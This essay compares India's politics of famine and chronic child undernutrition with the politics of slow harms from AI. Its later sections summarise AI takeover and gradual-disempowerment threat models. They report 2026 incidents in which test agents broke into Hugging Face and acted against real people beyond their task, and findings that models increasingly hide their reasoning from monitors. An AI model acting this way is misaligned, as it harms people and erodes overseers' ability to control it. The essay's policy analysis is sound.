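Tamil Nadu also ran a less famous project for children under three, which the World Bank helped fund from 1980. Workers weighed each child every month and gave extra food only to those who were not growing properly. The World Bank's evaluators found that severe undernutrition fell by a third to a half. The project reached children at the age when growth falters most, but it never had the political appeal of the lunches.

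Forty years later, Tamil Nadu's children are better nourished than most in India. According to IIPS, 20.7 per cent were stunted and 23.2 per cent underweight in 2023-24, against 29.3 and 31.8 per cent nationally. But although the state is the one best known for feeding children, only 20.6 per cent of those aged 6 to 23 months got an adequate diet, and wasting had risen from 14.6 to 17.4 per cent since the previous survey.

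Everyday hunger became a political issue in Tamil Nadu without a famine, which supports Drèze and Sen's view that it can. The choice of school lunches over infant feeding fits the visibility theory better. The power account is also plausible, because both parties grew out of a movement against Brahmin dominance and depended on lower-caste votes.

### The right-to-food case

In 2001 campaigners turned to the courts. Rajasthan was in its third year of drought, and the central government was holding more grain than ever before. Its stocks had grown from about 18 million tonnes in 1998, close to the official norm, to more than 50 million by 2001.

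In an article on the website India Together, Sen explained how food stocks could grow while people went hungry. The government paid farmers high prices, which encouraged them to grow more but made food more expensive for anyone who had to buy it, so the surplus piled up in government stores. Large farmers gained most, but small farmers gained a little too, and politicians could defend the policy by pointing to the small farmers. Casual labourers and slum dwellers, who bought all their food, had no comparable lobby.

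The People's Union for Civil Liberties (PUCL), a human rights group, petitioned the Supreme Court in April 2001. Its members in Rajasthan had seen grain rotting outside full depots while families nearby went without food. PUCL argued that the constitutional right to life includes a right to food, and that the state had ignored its own Famine Code. The news media, which rarely cover chronic hunger, reported the contrast between hungry villagers and rotting grain.

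On 28 November 2001 the court ordered every state government to serve cooked lunches in its primary schools within six months. It also ordered them to provide working anganwadis, the centres that feed and weigh younger children, in every settlement. The two orders are useful to compare because the same court gave them to the same governments on the same day.

Some 50 million children were getting school lunches by the time Drèze wrote about the programme, although Bihar, Jharkhand, Uttar Pradesh and West Bengal had still not complied. In Rajasthan, the number of girls enrolling in the first year of school had risen by nearly 20 per cent in one year. The order on anganwadis had made no impact. Drèze attributes the difference to public pressure, because campaigners in many states had fought for the lunches but few had fought for the anganwadis.

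Drèze was one of those campaigners, so he may overrate their effect. The lunches were also easier to provide because schools already had buildings and teachers, and the children came every day, whereas many settlements needed a new centre and a new worker. The comparison is still strong evidence that a legal right achieves little by itself. Drèze makes the same point more generally, arguing that if a girl is undernourished because her family gives her less food than her brother, a court can hardly solve the problem by putting her parents on trial.

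The court became more specific in December 2006, when it told the national government to have 1.4 million anganwadis working within two years. The government missed the deadline, but the number of centres roughly doubled between 2004 and 2014. Judges could count the centres but not how many mothers the workers had persuaded to feed their babies lentils as well as rice. Most of the new centres, like the old ones, had a single overworked employee.

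### Chhattisgarh's cheap rice

Chhattisgarh became a separate state in 2000. It was poor, and almost a third of its people belonged to Scheduled Tribes, so few critics of unequal power would have expected its ration shops to work well. Raman Singh of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) became chief minister in December 2003. The next year his government transferred the shops from private dealers to village councils, cooperatives and women's groups. It later delivered grain directly to the shops, computerized the records, and gave ration cards to many more families.

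In 2007 the price of subsidised rice in Chhattisgarh fell to 3 rupees a kilogram. Both main parties promised still cheaper rice in the 2008 state election. The BJP won that election and the next one, and its chief minister, Raman Singh, got a nickname meaning roughly "the rice holy man".

The economist Reetika Khera estimated how much grain went missing by comparing the amount the government supplied to ration shops with the amount households reported buying in the National Sample Survey, the government's main survey of spending. She counted the difference as leakage. By this method, Chhattisgarh's losses fell from about 52 per cent of the grain supplied in 2004-05 to about 10 per cent in 2009-10.

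This is a remarkable improvement, but elections may explain only part of it. Prasad Krishnamurthy, Vikram Pathania and Sharad Tandon found that people in Chhattisgarh had begun buying more rice from ration shops before Singh's reforms. An earlier Congress government had greatly increased the amount of rice the state bought from its own farmers, which gave the shops more to sell.

The same economists found that the reforms also improved diets. Families in Chhattisgarh began to buy more pulses, vegetables and animal products than similar families across the state border, probably with the money they saved on rice. Other studies of grain subsidies have been less encouraging. Neeraj Kaushal and Felix Muchomba, for instance, found that a larger subsidy made Indian families switch from coarse grains to rice and wheat without getting more calories or protein overall.

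Stunting among children in Chhattisgarh fell from 52.9 per cent in 2005-06 to 37.6 per cent in 2015-16, a drop of 15 percentage points, compared with 10 in India as a whole. Shirisha, Muraleedharan and Vaidyanathan (2022), in *Wealth related inequality in women and children malnutrition*, found that the gap in thinness between the state's richest and poorest women narrowed from about 40 percentage points to 25. It narrowed from 41 to 19 in Tamil Nadu and from 39 to 28 nationally. Rice was one possible cause of Chhattisgarh's progress, but the state had also trained a volunteer health worker for almost every hamlet.

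Chhattisgarh's results in the latest survey were mostly worse. Stunting fell again, from 34.6 to 27.5 per cent, but underweight rose from 31.3 to 34.7 per cent, wasting from 18.9 to 21.1 per cent, and the share of men who were too thin from 17.4 to 26.4 per cent. Rice was cheap or free throughout, so something other than its price must explain the increases, unless the measurements are wrong.

The BJP lost Chhattisgarh's 2018 election, winning only 15 of the 90 seats. Both it and Congress offered cheap rice by then, but Congress also promised to pay farmers much more for their paddy and cancel their loans. The defeat fits Mani and Mukand's model, in which voters subtract the effort they expect from any government before judging the result, so a benefit that everyone expects should win few votes.

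Chhattisgarh's government repaired a corrupt system within about five years, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that the Indian state is too weak to serve the rural poor. But weighing out rice is repetitive work that requires little judgement, the kind of work Pritchett expects such a state to manage.

### The employment guarantee, the 2013 Act and free grain

Congress promised guaranteed rural work before it won the 2004 national election, and parliament passed the National Rural Employment Guarantee Act the following year. The Act gave each rural household a right to 100 days of paid manual work a year, which turned the old method of drought relief into a permanent programme. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar ran a large trial in Andhra Pradesh in which randomly chosen areas got a more reliable payment system for the workers. Poor households in those areas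 earned about 13 per cent more, mostly because private employers had to raise wages as well. The Act also required childcare at worksites with five or more young children, but inspectors and researchers seldom found any, so a mother who took the work could earn more but have less time to feed her baby.

Congress won again in 2009, after promising a right to cheap grain. Parliament passed the National Food Security Act in September 2013. It entitled about two thirds of Indians, some 800 million people, to buy 5 kg of grain each a month, at 3 rupees a kilogram for rice or 2 for wheat. The poorest households were entitled to 35 kg a month. The Act also included school lunches, meals for younger children, and a payment of at least 6,000 rupees to almost every pregnant woman.

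Eight months later Congress won only 44 of the 543 seats in the lower house. Most states had not yet begun to carry out the Act, so few voters had received anything under it. Corruption scandals and high inflation had also hurt the party, and cheap grain was very unlikely to have prevented its defeat.

The new BJP government, under Narendra Modi, kept providing the grain but neglected the payments to mothers. The same Act provided for both, and a family could easily check whether it had received either. Payments began only in 2017, at 5,000 rupees and for the first child only. Paying 6,000 rupees for each of India's 23 million births a year would cost about 138 billion rupees, but the government budgeted 25 billion for the scheme in 2019-20.

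In April 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the government began giving an extra 5 kg of free grain per person. It ended the extra ration in December 2022 but made the ordinary ration, which had cost 3 rupees a kilogram, free. This saved a family of five 75 rupees a month. In November 2023 Modi announced at an election rally in Chhattisgarh that the free grain would continue for another five years. The government put the cost at 11.8 trillion rupees, or nearly 2.4 trillion a year.

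There is good evidence that the subsidized grain helps. Aditya Shrinivas, Kathy Baylis and Benjamin Crost followed families in eight states before and after the 2013 Act and found that larger subsidies reduced stunting, partly because families spent the savings on more varied food. They estimated that the expansion prevented stunting in about 1.8 million children. The benefit is large, but India still has roughly 34 million stunted children.

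The programme also missed many people because the government still based the number of beneficiaries on the 2011 census. Drèze, Khera and Meghana Mungikar estimated in 2020 that this left out about 100 million people who should have qualified. People without ration cards have much less influence than recipients who would lose their grain if the government cut it.

### Why parties promise grain but neglect infants' diets

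A one-year-old listed on the family's ration card gets 5 kg of free grain a month, the same as an adult. That supplies about 580 calories a day, slightly more than the WHO says a breastfed child of that age needs from solid food. But grain is only one food group, and an adequate diet for a breastfed child includes at least four. A government can therefore provide enough calories for every infant in India and still leave most of them without an adequate diet.

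The share of children aged 6 to 23 months who got an adequate diet rose only from 11.0 per cent in 2019-21 to 15.3 per cent in 2023-24. At that pace, it would take about thirty years to reach half. Gunnal, Bagaria and Roy found similarly slow progress in *Regional patterns in minimum diet diversity failure and associated factors* (2024), using a looser measure that counts only the variety of foods. The share of children who did not meet it fell from 87.4 per cent in 2005-06 to 77.1 per cent in 2019-21.

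More mothers now start giving solid food at the right age. The share of children aged six to eight months given both solids and breast milk rose from 45.9 to 59.5 per cent between the last two surveys. The Wire reports gains of more than 20 percentage points in Uttar Pradesh, Haryana, Jharkhand, and Jammu and Kashmir. But the first solid food is often just rice or bread, and the share of younger babies fed only breast milk, as doctors recommend, fell from 63.7 to 55.8 per cent.

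Official nutrition standards had the same bias towards calories. A minister's answer in the Rajya Sabha (2024) described the old standards under the 2013 Act as "largely calorie-specific". The government revised them in 2023 to include more protein, healthy fats and vitamins, though the change helps only those children who receive the food.

The visibility theory explains much of this pattern, but some benefits that families can easily check have also done badly.

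| Measure | Can families check it? | Organised interests | Value to a one-year-old | What governments did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap or free grain | Yes | Grain farmers support it | Calories, little variety | Gave it to about 800 million people |
| School lunches | Yes | Little opposition | None directly | Extended them nationwide after 2001 |
| Eggs | Yes | Some vegetarian groups oppose them | High | Left the choice to states, and several refused |
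| Payments to pregnant women | Yes | No strong lobby | High, through the mother | Paid late and cut the amount |
| Home visits and feeding advice | Hardly | No strong lobby | High | Left them mostly to overworked anganwadi workers |

In 2015 the chief minister of Madhya Pradesh, Shivraj Singh Chouhan, refused to allow eggs in the state's anganwadis. Vegetarianism is most common among upper castes, while many of the children who use anganwadis come from Dalit and tribal families that eat eggs when they can afford them. Families can check whether they have received eggs as easily as they can check a rice ration, so the refusal seems to reflect unequal power much more than a lack of visibility.

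Grain, on the other hand, has the backing of the farmers who sell it. Those in Punjab, Haryana and Chhattisgarh vote partly on the price the government pays them. Politicians may therefore favour grain as much because of the farm lobby as because of hungry voters.

The size of a group also affects whether parties court it. Since 2023, parties in several states, including Madhya Pradesh and Maharashtra, have won elections after promising or paying women 1,000 rupees or more a month. Women voters clearly have influence, but only about 17 million women, or about one adult woman in thirty, are pregnant at any one time. A party that wants women's votes will do better by paying all of them, and some of that money may reach infants anyway.

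The difficulty of preventing undernutrition also explains part of the pattern. Feeding a one-year-old well takes time, patience and several kinds of food every day, and no ration shop can supply all of that. But the government already knew how to send money to hundreds of millions of bank accounts, so difficulty cannot explain why it paid mothers less than the law required.

### Surveys that came late or not at all

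Chronic undernutrition shows up mainly in statistics, so survey figures might create political pressure to act, as reports of starvation do in a drought, but only if governments collect and publish the figures.

India held national elections in 2009 and 2014, during the ten-year gap between the third and fourth rounds of the National Family Health Survey. Both elections followed some of the fastest economic growth in the country's history, but voters had no new nutrition figures from the survey in either year.

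A charity, the Naandi Foundation, partly filled the gap. In 2011 its HUNGaMA survey (short for Hunger and Malnutrition) measured more than 100,000 children in 112 districts. It concentrated on 100 of the worst-off districts, where 59 per cent of young children were stunted. The share who were underweight was 42 per cent, down from 53 per cent in an earlier survey. The survey also found that 92 per cent of mothers had never heard the word "malnutrition", so they were unlikely to vote on it.

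Prime Minister Manmohan Singh released the HUNGaMA findings in January 2012. He made his remark about national shame at the release and added that India could not rely on the anganwadi programme alone. Newspapers reported his words prominently, and later that year the cabinet approved a larger budget and a reorganisation for the programme. The findings made news without a drought or a scandal, but a group of young politicians from several parties had helped to promote the survey, which is rare.

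The pressure did not last. In its 2015-16 budget the next government cut the programme's central funding by about half, saying the states were now getting a larger share of tax revenue. Maneka Gandhi, the minister in charge, complained publicly that the cuts had made it hard to pay the workers. The government later restored some of the money.

The same government was also slow to release the Rapid Survey on Children, which the previous, Congress-led government had carried out with UNICEF in 2013-14. The survey found that stunting had fallen to 38.7 per cent nationally but was higher in Gujarat, where Modi had been chief minister for twelve years. Officials held back the report while they checked the methods, and published it only after The Economist obtained the figures in 2015.

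In 2019, a few months after the general election, the Indian newspaper Business Standard obtained the unpublished results of the government's 2017-18 survey of household spending. After allowing for inflation, average spending per person had fallen by 3.7 per cent since 2011-12, and rural spending on food had fallen by about 10 per cent. The government said the data were of poor quality and refused to publish the survey. It released no other until 2024, so for over a decade researchers had no new official figures on what Indians spent on food.

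The official objection may have been partly right, since household surveys in India miss a good deal of spending, but publishing the results with a warning would have let others judge. It matters more for Drèze and Sen's account that a government can withhold a survey much more easily than it could hide a drought from reporters and opposition politicians, who can go to a village and talk to people.

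### The 2026 dispute over missing indicators

The most recent argument began on 29 May 2026, when the health ministry released the NFHS-6 fact sheets. Surya (2026), in *Key indicators missing in National Family Health Survey-6 fact sheet*, reported that the number of indicators had fallen from 131 to 101. According to South First's *Suppressing data?* (2026), the ministry had dropped 43 indicators, including all seven for anaemia, and added 13. Infant and child deaths, the sex ratio at birth, sanitation and cooking fuel were also missing. The Wire (2026) noted that some of these figures would have shown how well at least two of Modi's flagship schemes had worked.

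Mallikarjun Kharge, the president of Congress, attacked the government over child nutrition on 4 June. Asianet Newsable reports that he cited figures showing that one in five children were wasted, a third were underweight, and 84 per cent of those aged 6 to 23 months lacked an adequate diet. He also accused the government of hiding data that exposed its failures. An opposition leader had used infant-feeding data to attack the government within a week of its release, which Drèze and Sen would once have thought unusual.

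The health minister, J. P. Nadda, replied two days later that Kharge's "half-knowledge is dangerous". According to *NFHS-6 shows remarkable transformation in healthcare under Modi government, says Nadda* (Bajeli-Datt, 2026), he compared the new figures with those of 2005-06, when Congress was in power. Stunting had fallen from 48 to 29.3 per cent, and births in hospitals and clinics had risen from 38.7 to 90.6 per cent.

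That comparison credits the BJP with much that happened before it took office. By the 2015-16 survey, about half of the fall in stunting had already occurred, as had more than three quarters of the rise in hospital births, which had reached 78.9 per cent. Most of the children in that survey were born while Congress governed. Kharge's figures were also selective, since the share of children who were wasted had been slightly higher under his own party. Voters who followed the exchange would have learned that many children were undernourished, but not which party had done more about it. Mani and Mukand's theory predicts this problem, which newspaper coverage did not solve.

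The ministry also responded to the charge of concealment. In The Pioneer's *NFHS-6 indicators not omitted* (2026), officials said the fact sheets were only a first stage and a full report would contain many more indicators. They said other official sources already covered deaths, sanitation and cooking fuel. The survey had not tested for anaemia because they doubted the finger-prick method used in earlier rounds. They said a separate survey by the Indian Council of Medical Research would provide better figures by using blood from a vein.

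The ministry's case on anaemia is reasonable, because fluid from surrounding tissue can dilute a finger-prick blood sample and make a healthy person look anaemic. But the survey could have kept the series going by testing some people with both methods. The argument about other sources is weaker. India's registration system publishes child death rates every year but, unlike the household survey, does not show how they differ between rich and poor families or between castes. The columnist Chatterjee (2026), in *India's Child Health*, counted the whole section on child deaths among the losses.

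The promised anaemia figures came out in late November. In *Over half of India’s reproductive-age women are anaemic*, Bajeli-Datt (2026) reports that the new survey took more than 170,000 blood samples. Nearly 56 per cent of women of reproductive age were anaemic, compared with 57 per cent in 2019-21. The rate among young children was 41.8 per cent, compared with 67.1 per cent in 2019-21.

Surya and Chandrashekar report in *New anaemia data raise questions over progress of Anaemia Mukt Bharat* that the ministry called this an "encouraging shift", while experts said the two surveys could not be compared. The surveys used different blood tests, and the new figure for children excludes babies under one, while the old figure included them from six months. Nearly half the money for the national anaemia programme had gone unspent, and it is easier to blame a government for that than for the anaemia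 rate. Nobody can yet say whether the programme has worked, because the old series has stopped and the new one has only one set of results.

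## What the contrast suggests about slow harms from AI

Some researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to do its worst damage as undernutrition does, through many small changes rather than a single event. If they are right, India's record suggests that governments may act quickly when an AI system does something dramatic but do little about gradual harm. No scholar seems to have applied Sen's argument about famine to AI, so this is only an analogy. An obvious weakness is that the gravest slow harms from AI are forecasts that may never come true, whereas undernutrition in India has been measured.

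### What researchers mean by slow harm

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described an early version of the idea in *What failure looks like* (2019). He doubted the usual picture of disaster, in which a powerful, malicious AI system takes its creators by surprise. He thought AI would make people much better at getting "what we can measure". Developers train a system by rewarding it for a high score, so it gets better at whatever the score measures. For example, a police force might use AI to reduce reported crimes without making anyone safer. As people hand more of these decisions to AI, they lose control of what is really happening, even though the figures keep improving. Christiano also described a more violent ending, in which AI systems that seek influence spread until they cause a sudden breakdown.

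Indian governments have done something similar without AI. They supply grain, which anyone can weigh, while most infants go without an adequate diet.

Carl Shulman, another researcher, replied to Christiano that a half-controlled world would be unstable. He expected people who still had fairly reliable AI to use it to repair the damage, and people who had lost it to soon lose everything else. Christiano agreed that the slow period might be brief, perhaps about a year. A period that short would greatly weaken the comparison with undernutrition, because Indian voters have had eighteen general elections in which to respond to it.

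The economist Robin Hanson objected to the size of the predicted harm. An "agency rent" is what an employee gains because the employer cannot fully check the work, as when a nurse draws a salary without turning up. Hanson thought Christiano was predicting agency rents so large that people would be worse off with capable AI than without it. According to *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI?*, Christiano did not think his scenario required such extreme rents.

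The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh defines slow harm more precisely in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She contrasts "decisive" risk, where one abrupt event ruins humanity's future, with "accumulative" risk, where smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. In her example, set in 2040, surveillance, faked news, mass unemployment and insecure household devices have already damaged the economy and people's trust in one another. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, people no longer know which information to believe, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

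Hunger and malaria combined in a similar way in Bengal. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, newspapers would naturally blame the disaster on the cyberattack. A government could then respond strongly to the attack and still ignore the conditions that made it so destructive.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody could track so many small effects well enough to predict a collapse. She replies that the real world is complicated, and that regulators could watch for dangerous combinations, as financial regulators do. But she leaves open where the danger thresholds are and how to recognise early warning signs. Without answers to those questions, it is hard to tell an accumulating catastrophe from a list of separate problems.

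### Gradual disempowerment

A third account does not depend on a final shock. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose influence over their economies, governments and cultures even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. The paper says these institutions serve people as well as they do because people can steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and because the institutions need people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, who may refuse an order.

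AI could weaken both sources of influence, in roughly these steps:

1. AI systems become cheaper and better than people at most work.
2. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to those that do not, and governments face similar pressure from rival countries.
3. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, so people have less power as workers and consumers.
4. Governments raise more of their revenue from AI companies and less from citizens, as some oil states do from oil, and have less reason to listen to them.
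5. AI companies use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which speeds up the earlier steps.

Some remedies could make matters worse. For example, taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would make citizens depend for their living on a government that no longer relied on their work.

A similar dependence helped protect Indian labourers in droughts, because larger farmers needed them at planting time. If machines had done the planting, the labourers would have had fewer allies.

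Unlike undernutrition, gradual disempowerment would weaken the vote, which is people's main means of objecting to it. Undernourished Indians have kept their votes, however hard it has been to use them. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to decide less and less.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group for leaving out resistance. He argues that their scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but almost none that slows the process. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811-12, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union (EU) to take different paths because their laws and institutions differ so much.

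The criticism is a good reason to doubt that people would lose their livelihoods quietly. But in all three of Jedlička's examples, workers could see the machine or the employer that threatened them, so the examples are less informative about harms that are hard to see, such as legislators coming to rely on AI for advice about which laws to pass. He also accepts that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect.

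### Four features that helped famine draw a response

Indian governments acted on famine for at least four reasons: it started suddenly, it caused deaths that reporters could count, it had a known remedy, and people could blame a minister for any delay. Chronic undernutrition had none of these features to the same degree.

Recent events in AI, one acute incident and two gradual trends, allow a rough test of whether the same features matter there.

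| | Break-in at Hugging Face | Models becoming harder to monitor | AI leading more AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden start? | Yes | No | No, but growth is fast |
| Identifiable victims? | Yes | None yet | None yet |
| Known remedy? | Partly: tighter security | Only partial substitutes | Disputed |
| Someone to blame? | OpenAI | No single company | Each company can point to its rivals |
| Main response so far | Independent inquiry, state lawsuit, tighter security | More research and voluntary standards | A short voluntary delay by one company |

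### The response to an incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. (An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision.) METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI. The state argues that poor safeguards made the attack foreseeable, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026).

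The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported an incident of its own in August. Agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken action against real people, which was not part of their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI then paused its riskiest tests, restricted the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and changed how it designed them. By 1 October it was able to resume most of the work.

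These responses were fast but may be narrow. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that AI companies quickly locked down their systems after the summer's incidents, but that their ability to detect a loss of control still lags behind what the systems can do. Publicity about starvation in Kalahandi had similarly limited effects.

### The response to two trends

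AISI's new safeguards depend partly on monitoring, which is getting harder. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and its "chain of thought", the text in which it works through a problem. In Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI researchers report that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that newer models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. Other methods cannot yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

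AISI published this finding on 2 December 2026, so it is too early to judge the response. But its researchers had warned of the problem in May, in Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues' *Loss of Oversight*, which drew on 25 interviews with experts. By October, AISI was saying that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it proposed developing better practices with the companies and said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". AISI is a research body and may be right to leave regulation to others, but its warning led to nothing comparable to the lawsuit in California.

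The second trend is the growing use of AI to develop better AI, which could speed up progress beyond people's ability to supervise it. Anthropic, a leading AI company, estimated in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. METR, which had access to internal data, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

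This trend did draw a response from Anthropic, whose safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In November the company announced that it had reached the threshold. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

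So a slow change can lead to action without a disaster, which counts against the simplest version of the analogy. But the incidents drew outside investigators and a court, while the response to the trends was voluntary. Three cases cannot establish a pattern, and these three are not independent. AISI used the summer's incidents to explain why monitoring matters, much as a drought can draw attention to people who were already hungry.

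### Reporting incidents and measuring trends

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires some AI companies to report serious incidents. It defines these as incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Since August 2025, companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report such incidents without undue delay. The Act sets a similar duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, usually with a deadline of 15 days. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, in some cases until August 2028.

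California's SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might therefore fall outside the law, unless the agents had also deceived their developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

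These definitions are poorly suited to slow harm. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If AI systems cost 4,000 businesses $500,000 each over several years, the total would be $2 billion, twice the threshold, but no single incident would come close to $1 billion. India's Famine Codes had the same limitation, since they made no provision for a village where children were always thin.

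Both systems also include some regular reporting. SB 53 requires the largest developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries could cover some of the dangers of AI-led research, but the law exempts them from public-records requests, so reporters and opposition politicians cannot use them the way their counterparts in India use the National Family Health Survey. In Europe, companies that sign a voluntary code of practice commit to updating the safety reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

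AISI comes closer to a public survey. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 advanced systems over two years, and the UK government has said it will become a regular publication. One encouraging finding was that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. However, the report makes no policy recommendations, and no minister has to act when a figure gets worse.

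These figures mostly concern what AI systems can do and how safe they are. Kulveit and colleagues also want to measure how much influence people keep. They suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and of major company decisions, and how much popular writing, music and film still comes mainly from people. For politics, they propose measuring how complicated laws have become and how well democratic procedures still affect policy. The political figures would be harder to collect than the economic ones because researchers would first have to agree on what counts as effective democratic influence.

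India's nutrition surveys suggest that measurement achieves little unless someone publishes the results and uses them. AI companies control much of the evidence about themselves. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up their own work.

A rule that requires a specific action when a figure is reached might work better. Anthropic's threshold is a step in that direction, but the company wrote the rule and decides when it applies. The governor of Bengal was similarly free to decide whether to declare a famine in 1943, though Anthropic, unlike him, did make its declaration. A public rule would let someone else make the declaration if a company refused.

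### Where the analogy breaks down

Undernutrition was an old condition in India, and people who have never known anything else may not notice that most children in their village are short. The changes AI brings are new, and many people can remember what their work was like before it. A jump from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months is also easier to report than a slow fall in stunting. These differences should make a response to AI more likely. But India has decades of nutrition data and an international standard for healthy growth. Kulveit and colleagues point out that nobody has a comparable standard for how well a government or an economy serves people, so gradual losses of influence may be harder to establish than stunting.

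The people affected by AI may also be far more powerful than the families of India's undernourished children, who mostly have little money or influence. AI may threaten the jobs of lawyers, programmers and journalists. Jedlička thinks such workers would be better able to organise than earlier victims of automation. Journalists might find it easier to make news of a harm when they are among its victims. This, too, makes a response more likely, at least for harms to professional workers.

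But AI also has powerful defenders. No lobby in India wants children to be undernourished, even if farmers care more about grain prices than about infants' diets. AI companies, their investors and their employees gain from AI's growth, and Jedlička expects them to form a political bloc to defend it. Influential people may therefore be on both sides, which makes the overall effect hard to predict.

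Remedies are less settled for AI than for undernutrition. That makes effective action less likely, because it is harder to campaign without specific demands to put to voters. Nutrition researchers broadly agree on what young children need, even if they disagree about what matters most. But Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) adds that no single agent is responsible for the process, and suggests managing much of the risk after companies have deployed AI, for instance by ensuring that people who lose their jobs can still meet their needs.

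International competition makes the problem worse. India could have fed its infants better without asking any other country to do the same. But a country that restricts AI may fall behind its rivals, so even a government under strong pressure at home might refuse to act alone.

Some harms from AI might also be impossible to reverse. A stunted child seldom recovers the lost height, but the country can still prevent stunting in children born later. Kerala and Tamil Nadu improved over several decades, and campaigners elsewhere could learn from them. If AI deprived people of real influence over their governments, they might have no later chance to regain it. This makes delay more dangerous and strengthens the case for acting on weaker evidence than a reversible harm would require. It does not make a response more likely, because politicians who expect to face voters in two years have little reason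 to worry about what will be irreversible in twenty.

Finally, the public is already worried about AI, even though it has not yet caused a catastrophe. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) reports that 64 per cent of American adults think AI is developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8 per cent think it is developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. By contrast, few mothers in India's HUNGaMA survey had heard the word "malnutrition".

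This is probably the best reason to expect governments to do more about AI than India did about undernutrition. But people who fear extinction may be imagining a sudden disaster, and could support rules to prevent one while paying little attention to a gradual loss of influence. Concern also does not always change policy, as the small American budget for disaster preparedness shows.
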